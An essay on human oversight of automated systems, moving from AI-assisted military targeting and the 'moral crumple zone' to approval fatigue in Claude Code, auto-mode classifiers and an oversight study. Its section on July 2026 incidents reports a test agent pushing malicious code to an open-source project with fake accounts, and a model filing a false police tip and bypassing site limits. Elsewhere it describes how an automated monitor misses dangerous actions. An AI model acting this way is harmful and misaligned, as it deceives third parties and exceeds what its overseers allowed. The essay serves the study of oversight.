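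On 21 November the conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Talks will continue until 2028. Under the decision as reported, countries are to keep drafting, and the required degree of human control remains undecided. In 2025 the convention's expert group discussed drafts that referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

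Those drafts also concerned weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention. Even a strict treaty on those terms could leave out an officer who approves a list of targets in a hurry. To cover Lavender or Maven, it would have to address the software that nominates targets and what a reviewer must check.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure. Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation had to take over in confusing conditions.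 Much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' errors.

The Israeli army's reply about Lavender would put an officer in that position. If the army's rules required an independent examination of every target, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a wrongly marked man broke them. But the officers said their superiors had approved the shortcut. The idea fits how responsibility was assigned, though Abraham's report does not describe anyone being punished. The officers also had some power, since one who could spend 20 seconds on each name could probably have spent two minutes on some of them, even if commanders would have disliked it.

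The public statements about Minab follow the pattern Elish describes. Palantir, Amodei and Petraeus have all pointed to a human decision, but none has said what information the person who made it had. No particular person has been blamed yet. That may change, because Reuters (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inquiry is of a type that can lead to disciplinary action.

A common objection is that commanders and politicians hold the real authority, so it is a mistake to look for the responsible person at the approval step. They decide how many targets to strike and what counts as a sufficient check. Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked depended on the threshold for calling someone a militant, and that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths per strike on a junior militant. In the United States, Hegseth drastically cut back an office that Congress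 had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

Decisions such as whether to keep a specialist team matter more than a single approval, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, and the team would catch half of them. An official who abolishes the team lets five more mistakes reach the approval step. An approver who reviews 50 of the targets will see an average of 0.5 mistakes, and may not recognise a mistake when one appears.

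The argument has limits. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day may know nothing about a school that one of them hits, and did not choose it as a target. Commanders largely control how many mistakes happen, while analysts and approvers have some control over which ones. Pressure from above can also lead to disaster without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

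Elish's idea will fit the Minab case closely if the Pentagon disciplines only the officer who approved the site, and that officer saw only a label that looked current. It will fit less well if the officer ignored a warning, or if the inquiry also holds responsible the people who left the 2019 note unread and removed the specialists who might have found the school.

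## Supervising software agents

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The person who sets its task is usually also its overseer. Because each task takes many steps, programmers who work with an agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions a day, most of them harmless, whereas an officer who reviews air strikes approves or refuses whole targets.

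### How an agent asks permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a well-documented example because the company publishes data on how people use it. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user to approve or refuse each proposed command or file change.

Users could loosen this arrangement by telling the agent to stop asking about a type of command, writing rules that allowed certain commands in advance, or switching off all prompts. They could also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but then they had to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needed to do.

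With the prompts off, users can still interrupt the agent, which gives them a halting role over the rest of the task but no veto window for a single action, because each action takes effect at once. If the agent deletes a folder in its third step and the user interrupts during the fourth, the folder is already gone. Often this hardly matters, since programmers keep earlier versions of their files. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. One of Anthropic's models made that estimate, often without seeing the wider system.

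### How supervision changes with experience

The same research compares new and experienced users of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It counts interruptions per turn, where a turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
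| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and most turns are short enough to watch. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of sessions began with all prompts off.

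Anthropic thinks many users approve software agents' actions by reflex, a habit it calls approval fatigue. The approval rate alone can't establish this, just as the fact that Spanish police officers followed VioGén's recommendations 95% of the time can't alone establish that they did so by reflex.

### Selective use or loss of authority

Anthropic favours an optimistic reading of the usage data, in which experienced users exercise their authority more selectively, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This reading fits well with a later finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users who reject that many plans but hardly any commands may be saving their attention for the decisions that shape the work.

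The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks against the pessimistic reading that users have mostly stopped checking, because it leaves out refusals at the prompts. If a new user sees ten prompts in each turn and has a 3% chance of refusing each one, that user refuses at least one action in 26% of turns, in addition to any interruptions. With one prompt per turn, refusals and interruptions together come to about 8%, close to the experienced users' 9%. Anthropic has not published the number of prompts per turn, so outsiders cannot tell whether users intervene more or less often overall as they gain experience.

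Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. This is expected if dangerous actions are rare, but it makes the interruption rate weak evidence of whether users would catch one.

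The most experienced users may also be unusual, and may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is easier to check than most work because people can test it before release.

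The authority users lose by switching off approval prompts depends on how well they used the prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor plant one clearly dangerous command among the prompts that each of 1,053 paid testers saw during a coding task. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. On these figures, automatic approval removes a check that caught about one dangerous command in seven. Real users may be more careful, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product.

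The study did not test whether people who let the agent run would have interrupted it in time. To find out whether users are exercising their authority selectively or have lost much of it, researchers would have to plant harmful steps in automatically approved sessions and follow the same users from their first weeks. Selective use would mean that, as users gained experience, they stopped more of the planted steps early enough to have prevented damage. If they kept interrupting slow agents but missed the planted steps, they would have lost much of their authority.

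### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic than Anthropic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

The argument starts with the workload of an agent's user, who must pursue a goal while judging whether each step is safe and what it might lead to. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they know less about its current state, and their skills may fade, as the endoscopists' may have done. Mitchell and colleagues are extending Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, an "irony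 of automation", that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that still need a person.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review more superficial. This could happen without any developer intending it. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper gives no example of an agent that has changed in this way.

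Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from aviation, medicine, programmers' accounts of their own work and a study of essay writing. The experiment with planted commands supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. It cannot show a lasting loss of ability, because the testers might have recovered after a night's sleep. Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so researchers could look for a lasting effect by testing the same people every few months.

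Mitchell and colleagues want developers to reserve prompts for consequential actions and let users review related work in one batch once it is finished. Software could also ask users to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or ask them questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Employers would provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. Reviewers would not benefit from approving the output or have productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

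Employers could also measure how well the oversight works. Warning signs include review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, a declining rate of disagreement, and reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Employers could plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data, and that staff might try to score well on the measures instead of reviewing carefully.

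Removing trivial prompts is probably the most promising of these remedies, given how quickly the testers' attention faded. Recording one's own view first has weaker support, because physicians who did so in the heart-sound trial were no more accurate. It would also add work to a job that already tires people.

The paper answers three objections:

- *People will adapt, as they did to search engines.* Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.
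- *Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.* They agree that these help, but point out that explanations take the same attention that is running out, and can make people trust a system too much. A better interface also cannot fix an overlong session.
- *Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' preferences is unreliable if those users no longer check carefully.

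The second reply is the best supported, since explanations barely helped clinicians who worked with a biased AI. The first is more open to dispute, because Anthropic's data suggest that people do adapt by changing how they supervise, although nobody knows yet whether they supervise well.

### Three months of reviewing conversations

Overseers can also lose interest while keeping their skills. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months, much longer than most experiments. The tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and had to comment on at least five a week.

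The tutors had a recording role, because they read the conversations afterwards and could not change what the assistant had told a student. The researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week 9, so the comments did not affect its behaviour before then.

The tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to do the task in their own way. But they were bothered by the repetition, the lack of contact with students and not knowing whether their comments made any difference. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". As the term went on, they brought it up less and less in their weekly meetings.

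In week 9 the researchers also changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, and send messages to students. Choosing conversations made the work less monotonous, and sharing them created some sense of community. One tutor said that messaging students gave them "more authority" to judge where things were going wrong. But the tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot overcome such doubts when overseers never see their interventions change anything.

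The study is only suggestive because it covered eight tutors on one course and had no comparison group. It also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it cannot show that their oversight got worse. Still, it suggests another drawback of recording roles, which is that people who cannot see their objections having any effect may put less care into later ones. Breaks and rotation would do little to fix this, but regularly telling reviewers what happened to their objections might do more.

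### A refused code change and a false police tip

Two incidents in July 2026 show how much depends on whether a reviewer sees an action before it takes effect. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring agents' hacking skills and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent proposing malicious code to a real open-source project, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. A maintainer rejected the code despite pressure from fake accounts.

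AISI's staff had more power than the maintainer because they could end every test. They ended them all within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and their monitoring was not designed to follow a test as it ran. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

In the second incident, a model in one of Anthropic's own evaluations submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Nobody at Anthropic had stopped the submission, and by October a log of the test was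 useful only for telling the police and preventing a repeat.

A maintainer had to accept the code before it could enter the project, while the tip needed nobody's approval. The maintainer was therefore not necessarily more alert than Anthropic's staff.

Both organisations responded by setting limits in advance. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI used to give agents internet access by default in tests like this one. Its staff must now justify that access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

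Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar automated check. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The check might not have caught the false tip, because that test deliberately sent the model to live web pages. Blocking web access would have prevented the tip whether or not anyone was watching, but it makes tests less realistic.

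### When software gives the approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most of its other apps. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review.

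Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that human review adds little for routine commands. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943.

The check did worse in an earlier test, when Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote then that the change was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

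Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports it for routine commands. The experiment is poor evidence about rare, consequential decisions, where a person might get one approval prompt a day instead of fifty in a session.

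In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Software therefore decides both what is dangerous and what the user has authorised.

People keep some authority over how it decides:

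| Who | What they can still do |
|---|---|
| User | Name trusted systems, add rules and exceptions, interrupt the agent, or go back to approving actions by hand |
| Organisation's administrator | Choose the default mode, turn auto mode off, or ban actions even when a user asks for them |
| Anthropic | Write the standard rules and the instructions on how the check interprets an action and the user's consent |

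All three have more control over types of action than over individual actions. As in the Polish job centres, discretion has moved towards the people who write the rules. A programmer who never opens the settings has in effect accepted Anthropic's policy. That policy can also override the programmer's earlier choices, because auto mode suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

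The check hands control back to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users therefore step in only when the check may be too strict, so even careful answers to its prompts will not reveal the dangerous actions it allowed. To find out how many there are, an organisation would have to audit a random sample of allowed actions or plant dangerous ones.

Many firms still have a person approve the finished work. At Nuro, one of the companies using auto mode, agents run overnight and leave proposed code changes for staff to review in the morning. The reviewer has the same power as the open-source maintainer but may have more to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more code changes. A reviewer who used to spend 12 minutes on each of 20 changes would have less than 10 minutes for each of 25 in the same total time. Rejecting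 a change keeps the code out of the product, but it cannot undo other actions the agent may have taken overnight, such as sending confidential data to an outside service.
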